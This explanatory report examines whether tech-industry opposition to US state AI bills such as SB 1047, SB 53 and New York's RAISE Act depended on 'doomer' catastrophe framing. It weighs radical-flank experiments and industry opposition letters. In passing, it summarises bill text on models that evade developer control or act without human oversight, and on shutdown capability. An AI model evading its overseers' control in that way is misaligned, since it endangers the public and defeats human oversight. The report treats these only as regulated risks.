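# Did industry opposition to state AI bills depend on "doomer" framing?

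## The state bills and the dispute over why they were opposed

The United States has no general federal law on artificial intelligence (AI), and states have been writing their own. State legislators introduced well over 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted more than 100, according to *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an update from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Technology companies, investors and trade associations fought several of the best-known bills.

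Writers disagree about why companies opposed the state bills. Some hold that calls to pause or ban advanced AI discredited moderate bills and gave industry its case against them. Others hold that companies objected to compliance costs, legal liability and different rules in each state, and would have objected regardless of what activists called for. People arguing about this often conflate whether companies opposed a bill, how hard they fought it, and how well their opposition worked. A company that would have opposed a bill anyway might still have fought harder or won more easily because the bill's backers had talked of human extinction.

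### Doomers and ban advocacy

"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, described doomers as pessimists who want guardrails against an alleged existential risk, and contrasted them with "accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible. Some people given this label also use it themselves. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported California's SB 1047, called its own side "AI doomers" in a post on the fight over the bill.

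Ban advocacy is narrower, covering only calls to pause, halt or prohibit the development of more powerful AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop.

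People can fear a catastrophe without asking for a ban. Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't call for a pause, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Catastrophe framing, meaning presenting a bill as a response to mass-casualty or extinction risks, was therefore never limited to people who wanted AI stopped. Opponents of a bill can also use it to make the bill look extreme.

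### How a state bill becomes law, and where companies can press

A legislator introduces a bill, and the chamber's leaders send it to one or more committees. Committee members hear witnesses, amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. If the full chamber passes the bill, the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill.

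California's SB 53 shows how many stages a state bill can go through. The state Senate passed an earlier version in May 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, and the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, then added most of its present content in the Assembly. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists Assembly committee votes on four dates between July 1 and September 11, followed by votes in the full Assembly and then the Senate.

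Companies can lobby at every stage of a bill, and even before the first. Moore (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* that OpenAI and Anthropic hired lobbyists in the Illinois capital and joined private talks while senators were assembling a package of AI bills. Senator Mary Edly-Allen had sponsored a version with extra rules on children's use of chatbots. She switched her support to a narrower bill, SB 315, after the talks produced what she called "recommendations and red lines". Anthropic had also backed the stricter version.

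At the committee stage, companies send letters and testify. California's committee staff publish an analysis of each bill that lists its supporters and opponents, including those who "oppose unless amended", who are in effect offering to drop their opposition if the bill is changed. Such offers can persuade legislators to make changes. *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the staff analysis of SB 53 from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists many cuts that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". For example, they dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

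Bills that would cost the state money must also pass an appropriations committee, which can hold them back without a recorded vote. Eight of the AI bills in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *2025 Legislative Bill Summary* (2025) stopped there. An author who lacks the votes to pass a bill on the floor can move it to the inactive file, where it remains pending.

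A company that has lost in both chambers has only the governor left to persuade. Governors may also bargain before a bill reaches them. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reported that Encode, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments. In New York, such bargaining is a formal step in which the governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators later pass a second one changing it, known as a chapter amendment. MultiState explains that these amendments range from technical corrections to changes that greatly weaken the bill. New York's legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to act. She reportedly threatened to veto it or replace the whole text with California's law, and then settled on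 a compromise with its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

### Frontier safety bills

Frontier safety bills put duties on the few developers of the most powerful AI models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* counts only a handful of them each session among the thousands of AI bills the firm tracks. Legislators decide which developers a bill covers by the amount of computation used to train a model, usually more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and by a financial test.

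SB 1047, which Wiener introduced in 2024, covered models above that threshold that also cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the threshold at roughly ten times the computation used to train any existing model. The bill's requirements changed as it moved through the legislature. Near its final form, it required developers to take "reasonable care" to keep their models from causing mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and to be able to shut a model down, as Fortune (2024) reported. Developers also had to give their safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable if a model under their direct control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles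 Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

The later bills rely on disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, to publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. It sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise concerns. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, that evades the control of its developer or user, or that carries out, without meaningful human oversight,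 a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislators first passed it, was stricter in one respect, since it forbade developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill text in ETO AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* defines critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damages. Illinois's SB 315 mostly follows the California and New York laws but adds a yearly independent audit from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's client guide, describes this as the first such mandate in the country.

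### Automated-decision bills and children's chatbots

Automated-decision bills regulate software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home, a school place or medical care. They usually aim to prevent discrimination. They apply to far more businesses because they cover the companies that use the software ("deployers") as well as those that build it.

Virginia's HB 2094 is typical. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it would have given developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems a duty of care to reduce foreseeable risks of unlawful discrimination. Developers would have had to disclose a system's intended uses and known limits, and deployers to assess its effects before using it and run a risk-management programme. The bill exempted banks, insurers and health-care entities that other laws already regulate, but not small firms. Colorado's SB 24-205, from the year before, has the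 same basic design, though observers considered Virginia's bill friendlier to business. In California, AB 1018 would make developers and deployers disclose more about decision systems in fields such as employment, housing, health care and criminal justice. SB 7, also in California, covered only employers, who would have had to notify workers about these systems and accept limits on their use.

A smaller family of bills concerns chatbots and children. California's AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 if the chatbot was foreseeably capable of things such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit exchanges with a child. HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), belongs to two families. It requires large frontier developers to publish a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. Those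 developers must also publish a child protection plan if they run a chatbot that has at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use.

### Rating each bill's tie to catastrophe framing

The rating depends on whether the people who drafted or sponsored the bill presented it chiefly as protection against catastrophe, and whether its text names mass-casualty harms. The tie is strong if both are true, partial if only one is, and absent if neither is. In California, "sponsor" can also mean an outside group that champions a bill alongside the legislator who wrote it.

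| Bill | State, year | Subject | Main duties | Main backers | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California, 2024 | Frontier safety | Reasonable care against mass-casualty harms; safety plan; ability to shut models down | Sen. Scott Wiener; Center for AI Safety Action Fund; Encode Justice; Economic Security California Action | Strong |
| SB 53 | California, 2025 | Frontier safety | Published safety framework; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Wiener; Encode Justice; Secure AI Project; Economic Security California Action; Anthropic | Strong |
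| RAISE Act (as first passed) | New York, 2025 | Frontier safety | Published safety protocol; incident reports within 72 hours; no release at unreasonable risk | Sen. Andrew Gounardes; Assemblymember Alex Bores | Strong |
| SB 315 | Illinois, 2026 | Frontier safety | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours; yearly outside audit | Sen. Mary Edly-Allen; Rep. Daniel Didech; Anthropic; OpenAI | Strong |
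| HB 286 | Utah, 2026 | Frontier safety and children's chatbots | Published public safety and child protection plans; incident reports | Rep. Doug Fiefia; Secure AI Project; Encode | Partial |
| SB 24-205 | Colorado, 2024 | Automated decisions | Reasonable care against discrimination; impact assessments; notices to consumers | Sen. Robert Rodriguez | Absent |
| HB 2094 | Virginia, 2025 | Automated decisions | Duty of care against discrimination; disclosures; impact assessments | Del. Michelle Maldonado | Absent |
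| AB 1018 | California, 2025 | Automated decisions | Disclosure by developers and deployers | Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan | Absent |
| SB 7 | California, 2025 | Automated decisions at work | Notice to workers; limits on employers' use | Sen. Jerry McNerney | Absent |
| AB 1064 | California, 2025 | Children's chatbots | No companion chatbots for minors if foreseeably capable of listed harms | Bauer-Kahan | Absent |

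Some of these ratings are judgement calls. New York's bill counts as having a strong tie because of what its sponsors said. Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, warned that AI in the wrong hands poses "catastrophic risks to humanity". Edly-Allen likewise spoke of acting "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in a release from the Illinois Senate Democrats. But a strong tie does not mean that radicals wrote the bill. Edly-Allen's bill was negotiated and had the support of two leading AI companies, and Schweikert (2026), in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, reported that legislators modelled it on the California and New York laws at the urging of industry lobbyists.

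The text of Utah's bill addresses catastrophic risk, but Rep. Doug Fiefia introduced it with the story of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after using ChatGPT (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans*). Two groups that had sponsored SB 53, Encode and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, endorsed the bill in Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public*.

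The ratings also correlate closely with the bill families, which makes comparison harder. If companies treated SB 1047 and Colorado's bill differently, the cause could be the talk of catastrophe, or it could be that SB 1047 applied to a few giant developers while Colorado's bill applied to thousands of ordinary employers and lenders. Comparing frontier bills with one another partly avoids this problem.

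None of the ten bills would have banned AI development. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that SB 1047 "does not ban the creation and use of AI above a certain compute threshold". That bill and the first RAISE Act would have let the state block or penalise the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This would have restricted particular products. AB 1064, a bill about children that contains no catastrophe language, came closest to banning a whole type of product.

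SB 1047's association with ban advocacy came from its backers and from rhetoric on both sides. One of its three sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had issued the extinction statement. Goldman noted that the center took money from Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism (EA), a philanthropic movement strongly concerned with existential risk from AI. When a list of supporters linked to that movement circulated, Garry Tan, head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things." But another sponsor, Economic Security California Action, had little to do with effective altruism or existential risk. Astral Codex Ten described it as a generic progressive nonprofit that wanted a public computing cluster, which Wiener put in the bill.

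Opponents had a basis for the connection in the same committee analysis that denied any ban. The analysis quoted the 2023 pause letter at length, including its call for a moratorium, to explain why the state needed to act. It also praised the bill as a strong framework for oversight in the face of possible human extinction.

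## The argument that radical demands weakened moderate bills

Some writers think moderate bills lose votes when they are linked to ban advocacy, as SB 1047 was. They argue that people who demand a halt to AI attract attention, opponents attribute that demand to everyone who wants AI regulated, and legislators then back away from modest rules they might otherwise have passed.

### Leicht on guilt by association

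The policy writer Anton Leicht made this argument in September 2025 in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. At the time, PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, was gaining support, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares were about to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers on how superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. Leicht favours some regulation of advanced AI, and he worried that a popular movement would harm the experts and policy groups already working for such regulation.

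Leicht wrote that few people outside those groups know the arguments for AI safety or can tell its factions apart. Protests get more publicity than policy papers, so protesters would shape what most people take AI safety to mean. A movement also needs simple claims and uncomfortable allies, and some of its members will go too far. He wrote that "a movement creates ammunition," which opponents can also use against moderate groups, especially when the same donors fund both.

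Leicht also expected a movement to make real public support look fake. Legislators treat a large number of calls as a sign of what many other voters think. If they learn that wealthy donors organised the callers, they may discount those calls and, later, spontaneous ones too. His example was the US Senate's 2025 vote to remove a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. He thought 99 senators voted that way because the opposition looked genuine, and that it would have influenced them less if safety groups had spent the previous months building a movement on the populist right.

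Leicht assumed that determined opponents of AI safety would attack it again. His argument explains why their attacks might succeed, but not why companies would want to attack.

Leicht added another mechanism in *Press Play To Continue* (2026), written after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a federal bill to stop data centre construction. Moderate legislators want to look careful about AI without looking hostile to technology. He thought they would find "no cheaper signal" than condemning the proposed moratorium, since they could reassure donors and give up little.

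Demands for a pause could either help or hurt moderate bills. In Leicht's description, the legislator condemns the pause to show that their own proposal is not anti-technology. The legislator is still making that proposal, and it looks milder next to a pause. Moderate bills lose only if legislators condemn a pause instead of regulating at all, or condemn the moderate bills along with it.

### Whether radicals can help moderates

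In research on social movements, a radical flank is a group with more extreme demands or tactics than the rest of its movement. The radical flank effect is the group's effect on support for the moderates. It is positive if the moderates look reasonable by comparison, and negative if people blame them for what the radicals say or do.

Leicht accepts that vocal activists have helped moderates in other movements if the public could clearly tell the two apart. He doubts this would happen with AI because the two groups share donors. He gave two further reasons in his essay on the pause.

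One reason is that the people calling for a pause have no moderate counterparts who share their goals. Moderate Democrats such as Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman rejected the whole premise of the data centre bill within hours, with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First", rather than proposing a gentler version. The other reason is that a diluted pause could be worse than none. Climate activists gain from almost any measure that cuts emissions, but if only the United States stopped building AI, Leicht argues, the chips, money and researchers would eventually move to other countries. Moderates who borrowed from the movement would also probably take up its worries about jobs and leave out catastrophic risk.

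The point about dilution concerns whether the resulting policy would make anyone safer, not whether a state bill loses votes. The point about missing moderates is relevant to state bills, but it fits Congress better than California or New York, where Wiener and Bores were proposing moderate measures against catastrophic risk. Leicht's preferred programme begins with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protection, which are the main contents of SB 53. He also concedes that effective policies always need overreaching ones to contrast with.

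Other observers are less worried about radicals. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that a radical flank can either draw attention to an issue or leave the whole movement "tarnished". She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, as an example of the benefits. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab credits the protests with drawing attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won policy changes. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, rejected the idea that involving the public in AI policy is very dangerous, and complained that some people treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god".

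Opinions about what counts as radical can also change. In September 2026, major AI developers backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow frontier AI development, as White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Slowing down is not the same as pausing, but after that it was harder to present all talk of restraint as a fringe view.

### The industry-side version

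Some opponents of SB 1047 went further than Leicht and argued that the bill was a doomer project from the start, so there was no moderate bill for radicals to discredit.

In 2024, before the governor had acted on the bill, the newsletter *From the New World* made this case by quoting its author's article in *Reason* and another by the policy analyst Dean Ball in *Pirate Wires*. According to Ball, doomers led almost all the groups working on AI policy when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and legislators listened to them because nobody else had offered advice. Other experts soon did so in Washington, but in Sacramento Wiener relied on the Center for AI Safety, which had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Ball called the center's leader, Dan Hendrycks, the "intellectual driving force" behind the bill and concluded that Hendrycks and the center had drafted it "in all but name".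 The newsletter's author added that supporters had later disguised a bill about slowing AI research as one about bioterrorism.

Supporters of the bill agree that the center's lobbying arm helped write it. But Ball also quoted the center's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said the center set up that arm after policymakers, including Wiener, asked for more direct help. Knowing who drafted a bill also doesn't explain why a company opposed it, because a company could dislike the drafters and still object mainly to the liability.

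If Leicht is right, a moderate sponsor could limit the damage by keeping a visible distance from people who want a ban. If the problem was instead the bill's origins, keeping that distance would look like concealment, and amendments would not satisfy anyone who distrusted the drafters' motives. *From the New World* also quoted the AI researcher Kenneth Stanley, who thought a narrower bill on "specific near-term harms" would be more useful. If many in industry agreed, companies would probably have opposed bills about discrimination or children less strongly.

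The doomer label remained in use after SB 1047. By April 2026, super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump were applying it to the AI safety community in general, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. They accused doomers of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI. Industry's allies evidently found the label useful, but it would have been useful whether the movement's radicals had provoked their opposition or had merely given them a convenient argument.

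### Experiments on radical flanks

Several researchers have tested the radical flank effect in similar experiments. They randomly assign people to read about either a radical or a moderate group, and also show everyone the same description of a second moderate group in the same movement. If people who read about the radical group rate the second group differently from those who read about the moderate one, reading about the radicals caused the difference.

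*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two of these experiments, run online with 1,116 people on animal rights and 1,656 on climate change. Both varied the first group's demands and tactics separately. In the climate experiment, the radical demand was to end all use of fossil fuels within a year, and the moderate one was to phase them out of cars and heating over 15 years. The radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars, while the moderate group held marches and teach-ins.

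Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both gains are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. Radical demands had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

That last result is the most relevant to AI. Ban advocates make radical demands, but most use moderate tactics, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. The nearest equivalent in these experiments is a group that holds peaceful marches to demand an end to fossil fuels within a year. Such groups had no clear effect on the moderates.

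The experiments also differ from the fight over SB 1047 in that participants read about two separate groups, one soon after the other, and nobody told them that the two were really the same. Simpson and colleagues warned that opponents could cancel or even reverse the benefit to moderates by persuading the public that the groups were the same. Those who called SB 1047 a doomer project were trying to persuade the public of this.

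Later experiments had mixed results. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) had people read invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. Among 485 people in Britain, a violent flank raised support for the peaceful group by half a standard deviation. Among 455 people in the United States, the gain was 0.16 standard deviations and not statistically significant. In *Replication of The Radical Flank*, Kane (2025) repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. Kane chose a sample large enough to detect the original effect, but detecting one as small as Simpson and colleagues found would take roughly 1,600 people.

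*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, a much larger experiment with 8,001 French citizens, found no gain for a moderate group either. Extreme protests also reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. In five of six earlier experiments, reported in *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020), extreme protests made people less favourable to the movement's central cause. These results are closer to Leicht's worry, because legislators vote on policies, not activist groups. But in both papers, the tactics rather than the demands put people off.

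*They're going too far*, an Austrian experiment with 1,407 people, found that a radical flank increased support for the moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions, the condition that Leicht considers essential. According to the University of Hamburg's *Study of the month*, Chamberlain and Madsen's 2025 review of the field found that radicals sometimes help moderates and sometimes harm them, and that harm is more likely when radicals use violence.

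In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and OpenAI's head of global affairs was among those who blamed doomers' rhetoric, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The research gives some reason to think such attacks could hurt moderates, but this one came too late to affect the votes on SB 1047 or SB 53.

None of these experiments involved lobbyists or legislators. Participants read a short text, said how much they supported a group or policy, and had no stake in the outcome. A company's lawyers read the bill and work out what it would require of their employer. Simpson and colleagues think the positive effect works by leading people to identify with a group, but the lawyers have no need to identify with the bill's backers. The findings are more relevant to legislators, who care what voters think and may not have time to study a technical bill,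 but who also hear from lobbyists, party leaders and colleagues. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about whether companies will oppose a bill, and only weak evidence about whether legislators will listen to those companies.

### The rival account

In August 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely gave a simpler explanation for the AI industry's opposition in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for catastrophes, and "no firm wants to be exposed to more liability". Lovely described the opposition as fierce and nearly uniform. He argued that companies were barely regulated and wanted to stay that way because they expected to make more money.

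Wiener's best evidence came from California's net neutrality law, which he had written earlier and which stops internet providers from favouring some online traffic. He told Lovely that telecoms and cable companies had insisted that Congress should handle the matter, while making it impossible for Congress to act. Opponents of SB 1047 also said they preferred a federal law. Nobody had presented net neutrality as protection against human extinction, so companies will evidently resist a state bill even when doomers have not provoked them.

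In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) similarly described the aim of the AI industry's largest super PAC as discouraging AI regulation in general.

Lovely's account has a weak point. Wiener had just narrowed SB 1047 to reduce opposition, partly by dropping a proposed new regulator. Some critics changed their minds, including Samuel Hammond, a fellow at a centrist think tank, who called the result "a very reasonable bill". Yet Lovely expected no major AI company except perhaps Anthropic to support it. If companies objected to the bill's terms, milder terms should have won some of them over. Perhaps they disliked the remaining liability. But a company that distrusted the bill's backers would also have withheld support, so SB 1047 alone cannot show whether the terms or the distrust drove the opposition.

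### Three questions about opposition

Leicht and Lovely could both be right, because they mostly explain different things. Lovely explains why companies opposed the bill, and Leicht explains why legislators might listen to those companies.

To tell these explanations apart, it helps to separate the three questions that people often conflate about a bill:

- **Existence:** did a company or trade association oppose it?
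- **Intensity:** how much money, staff time and political effort did opponents put into fighting it?
- **Effectiveness:** how much did that effort change the bill's text or its chance of becoming law?

For each question, the test is whether the answer would have been different without the catastrophe framing. The result depends on what else is imagined to change. Without people worried about extinction, SB 1047 might not have existed for companies to oppose, but that does not show whether the framing affected their opposition. A useful comparison keeps the bill's duties the same and changes only its backers and how they present it.

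Companies may also have had more than one reason to object, each sufficient on its own. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose a company opposes any bill that either imposes costly duties or comes from people it regards as doomers. If a bill has both features, the company would still oppose it with either one removed. Its opposition then does not depend on the doomers' involvement, even if its executives sincerely dislike them.

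A company's reasons for opposing a bill may add up, so the bill's backers can affect how hard the company fights even if it would oppose the bill anyway. To use invented figures, it might spend $300,000 fighting a costly bill and another $100,000 if it also considers the backers dangerous. Without the doomers, it would still have opposed the bill but spent a quarter less.

### An example with invented numbers

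Catastrophe framing can also defeat bills without changing the amount of opposition. The figures in this table are all invented and describe 200 bills with identical duties. The backers of 100 bills talk about consumer protection, and the backers of the other 100 talk about human extinction.

| | Consumer framing | Catastrophe framing |
|---|---|---|
| Bills introduced | 100 | 100 |
| Bills that companies oppose | 90 | 90 |
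| Opposed bills that pass | 36 (40%) | 18 (20%) |
| Unopposed bills that pass | 7 (70%) | 7 (70%) |
| **All bills that pass** | **43** | **25** |

Framing caused 18 more of the catastrophe bills to fail, but counting opposition letters would not reveal this effect because companies oppose 90% of the bills in both groups. If companies spent the same amount fighting each opposed bill, all 18 additional failures occurred because legislators found the same opposition more persuasive. If companies spent twice as much on the catastrophe bills, more intense opposition could explain some or all of those failures.

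In this example, ordinary opposition still accounts for many of the defeats. If 70% of bills would pass without any opposition, companies stop 27 of the consumer bills, which involve no talk of extinction, and 45 of the catastrophe bills. Framing therefore accounts for 18 defeats, but most of the defeated catastrophe bills would have run into trouble anyway.

### What each account predicts

The real record has no matched groups of 100 bills, but the two accounts still imply different patterns in it. In the table below, "business interests" covers compliance costs, liability, competition and the wish for a single federal rule.

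| Evidence | If catastrophe framing mattered most | If business interests mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | Opponents concentrate on extinction claims, calls for a pause and the backers' ties, and raise few objections to similar duties in other bills | Opponents concentrate on specific duties, liability and conflicting state rules, and make the same complaints about discrimination bills |
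| Money | Spending rises with a bill's tie to catastrophe framing and targets the sponsors of such bills | Spending rises with the cost of a bill and the number of firms it covers, and supports preemption of state AI laws of every kind |
| Vetoes | Governors mostly veto bills with a strong tie, and object to speculative or extreme fears | Governors veto costly bills with or without a tie, and object to their burden, scope or effect on innovation |
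| Votes | Legislators desert bills with a strong tie, especially after prominent calls for a ban such as the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill | Support depends on a bill's duties and which local businesses it affects, and changes little after calls for a ban |
| Outcomes | Bills with a strong tie keep failing even after sponsors weaken them | Weaker bills pass with the same backers, while costly bills fail without any doomers behind them |

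Letters are weaker evidence of motive than they look, because lobbyists choose the arguments they expect to persuade a particular legislator or governor. A letter may dismiss a bill's concerns as science fiction when the company cares only about liability, or complain about paperwork when the company detests doomers. Spending is harder to disguise, but companies rarely have to report how much they spent on a single bill.

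If Lovely is right about why companies object and Leicht is right about why they win, companies' letters and spending should follow their business interests. Bills with strong ties to doomers should also be vetoed or voted down more often than the duties they impose could alone explain. Finding the same complaints in every letter would therefore count against the idea that doomers caused the opposition, but would not show whether they made it more effective.

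## What opponents wrote to legislators and governors

Companies and trade associations explained their opposition to state AI bills in letters to legislators and governors, though the letters give only the reasons they chose to state. If catastrophe framing caused the opposition to SB 1047, we would expect letters against it to focus mainly on far-fetched risks and the people behind the bill, and letters against discrimination bills to raise different objections.

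### Six letters against SB 1047

Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, wrote to the chair of the California Senate Judiciary Committee on March 11, 2024, about a month after Wiener introduced the bill. Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that developers would have to engage in "speculative fiction about imagined threats of machines run amok". It also had more practical objections. Developers would have to rule out dangerous abilities before training a model, when nobody could know what it would be able to do, and would be responsible for abilities that outsiders added later. The association also argued that the bill would protect the largest developers from newcomers by treating existing models more leniently than new ones. It thought the liability rule alone could halt development of the most powerful models, and added that this seemed to be the bill's "transparent aim".

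In May, Ronak Daylami, a lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), wrote to the Senate Appropriations Committee for ten groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In the letter, *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the coalition objected that developers could not tell which models the bill covered or how close to a dangerous ability a model was allowed to come. It also objected to fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, and to a new state regulator whose standards might conflict with federal ones. The coalition did not claim that the risks were imaginary, and it faulted the bill for missing the "very real risks posed by small but malicious models".

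Two letters came from investors in early August. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, sent Wiener a 14-page letter with seven main objections, most of them about startups, liability, vague wording and open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. It also argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened trade between states. The firm didn't call the risks speculative, but it said the bill would add little because building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks were already crimes. NVCA (2024), the National Venture Capital Association, didn't dismiss the risks either, but wrote that startups with small teams would struggle to comply and might leave California.

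The last two letters went to Governor Gavin Newsom. On August 28, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter from eight groups, including the trade association NetChoice and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The signatories' "fundamental" objection was that SB 1047 regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. But they also spent a section arguing that the harms the bill was meant to prevent were "entirely theoretical". They noted that nobody had used such a model to cause mass casualties, and cited research that language models pose no existential threat to humanity. That research addressed the fears of some of the bill's backers rather than its text, which covered mass casualties and costly damage, not extinction.

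On September 6, CalChamber and 13 other groups asked for a veto in CalChamber's *SB 1047 (Wiener) Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). They complained that the bill responded to threats that did not seem imminent by regulating technology that did not yet exist. They devoted much more of the letter to liability, vague terms, the need for federal rules, and a requirement that data centres collect information about customers who might train powerful models.

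In the table below, "main" means the writers developed a reason at some length, "brief" means they mentioned it in passing, and a dash means they didn't use it.

| Letter on SB 1047 | Compliance cost | Broad, vague or unworkable duties | Liability and penalties | Federal policy or uniformity | Harm to small firms, startups or open models | Speculative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress, March | – | Main | Main | – | Main | Main |
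| Daylami for ten groups, May | Brief | Main | Main | Main | Main | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz, August | Main | Main | Main | – | Main | – |
| NVCA, August | Main | Main | Main | Main | Main | – |
| Joint letter from eight groups, August | Brief | Main | Main | – | Brief | Main |
| CalChamber and 13 other groups, September | Brief | Main | Main | Main | Main | Brief |

Andreessen Horowitz gets a dash for federal uniformity because it argued that the Constitution forbade the bill, not that Congress should regulate AI instead.

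All six sets of writers objected to liability and to duties they considered unworkable. Three called the risks speculative, but only two of those emphasized the point. None of the six mentioned effective altruism, the Center for AI Safety or the 2023 pause letter. Critics such as Garry Tan attacked the bill's backers on social media, but the groups that wrote to officials in Sacramento did not repeat those attacks. Chamber of Progress came closest when it suggested that the bill's real purpose was to stop development.

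According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and Meta wrote that it feared developers would stop releasing open-source models. Y Combinator and more than 130 startup founders claimed that software developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener disputed this, since the bill's criminal penalties applied only to lying to the state about a model's design or testing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce told Newsom that the bill would deter small businesses from building on open-source models.

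### The case without speculative risk

Daylami's May letter and the letters from Andreessen Horowitz and NVCA contained no claim that the risks were speculative. CalChamber's September letter contained a few sentences making that claim, but in some of its other arguments the coalition assumed that the danger was real. It warned that SB 1047 would stop California companies from building AI that could protect people against dangerous models from elsewhere. It also complained that cheaper models could cause the same harms without falling under the bill.

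Without the "doomer" framing, the joint letter would lose part of one of its three main sections but keep its central complaint about regulating development rather than misuse. Chamber of Progress would lose the most, including its liveliest passage, but could still object that developers cannot certify a model before training it, that they should not be held responsible for what others do to it, and that the bill favoured established companies.

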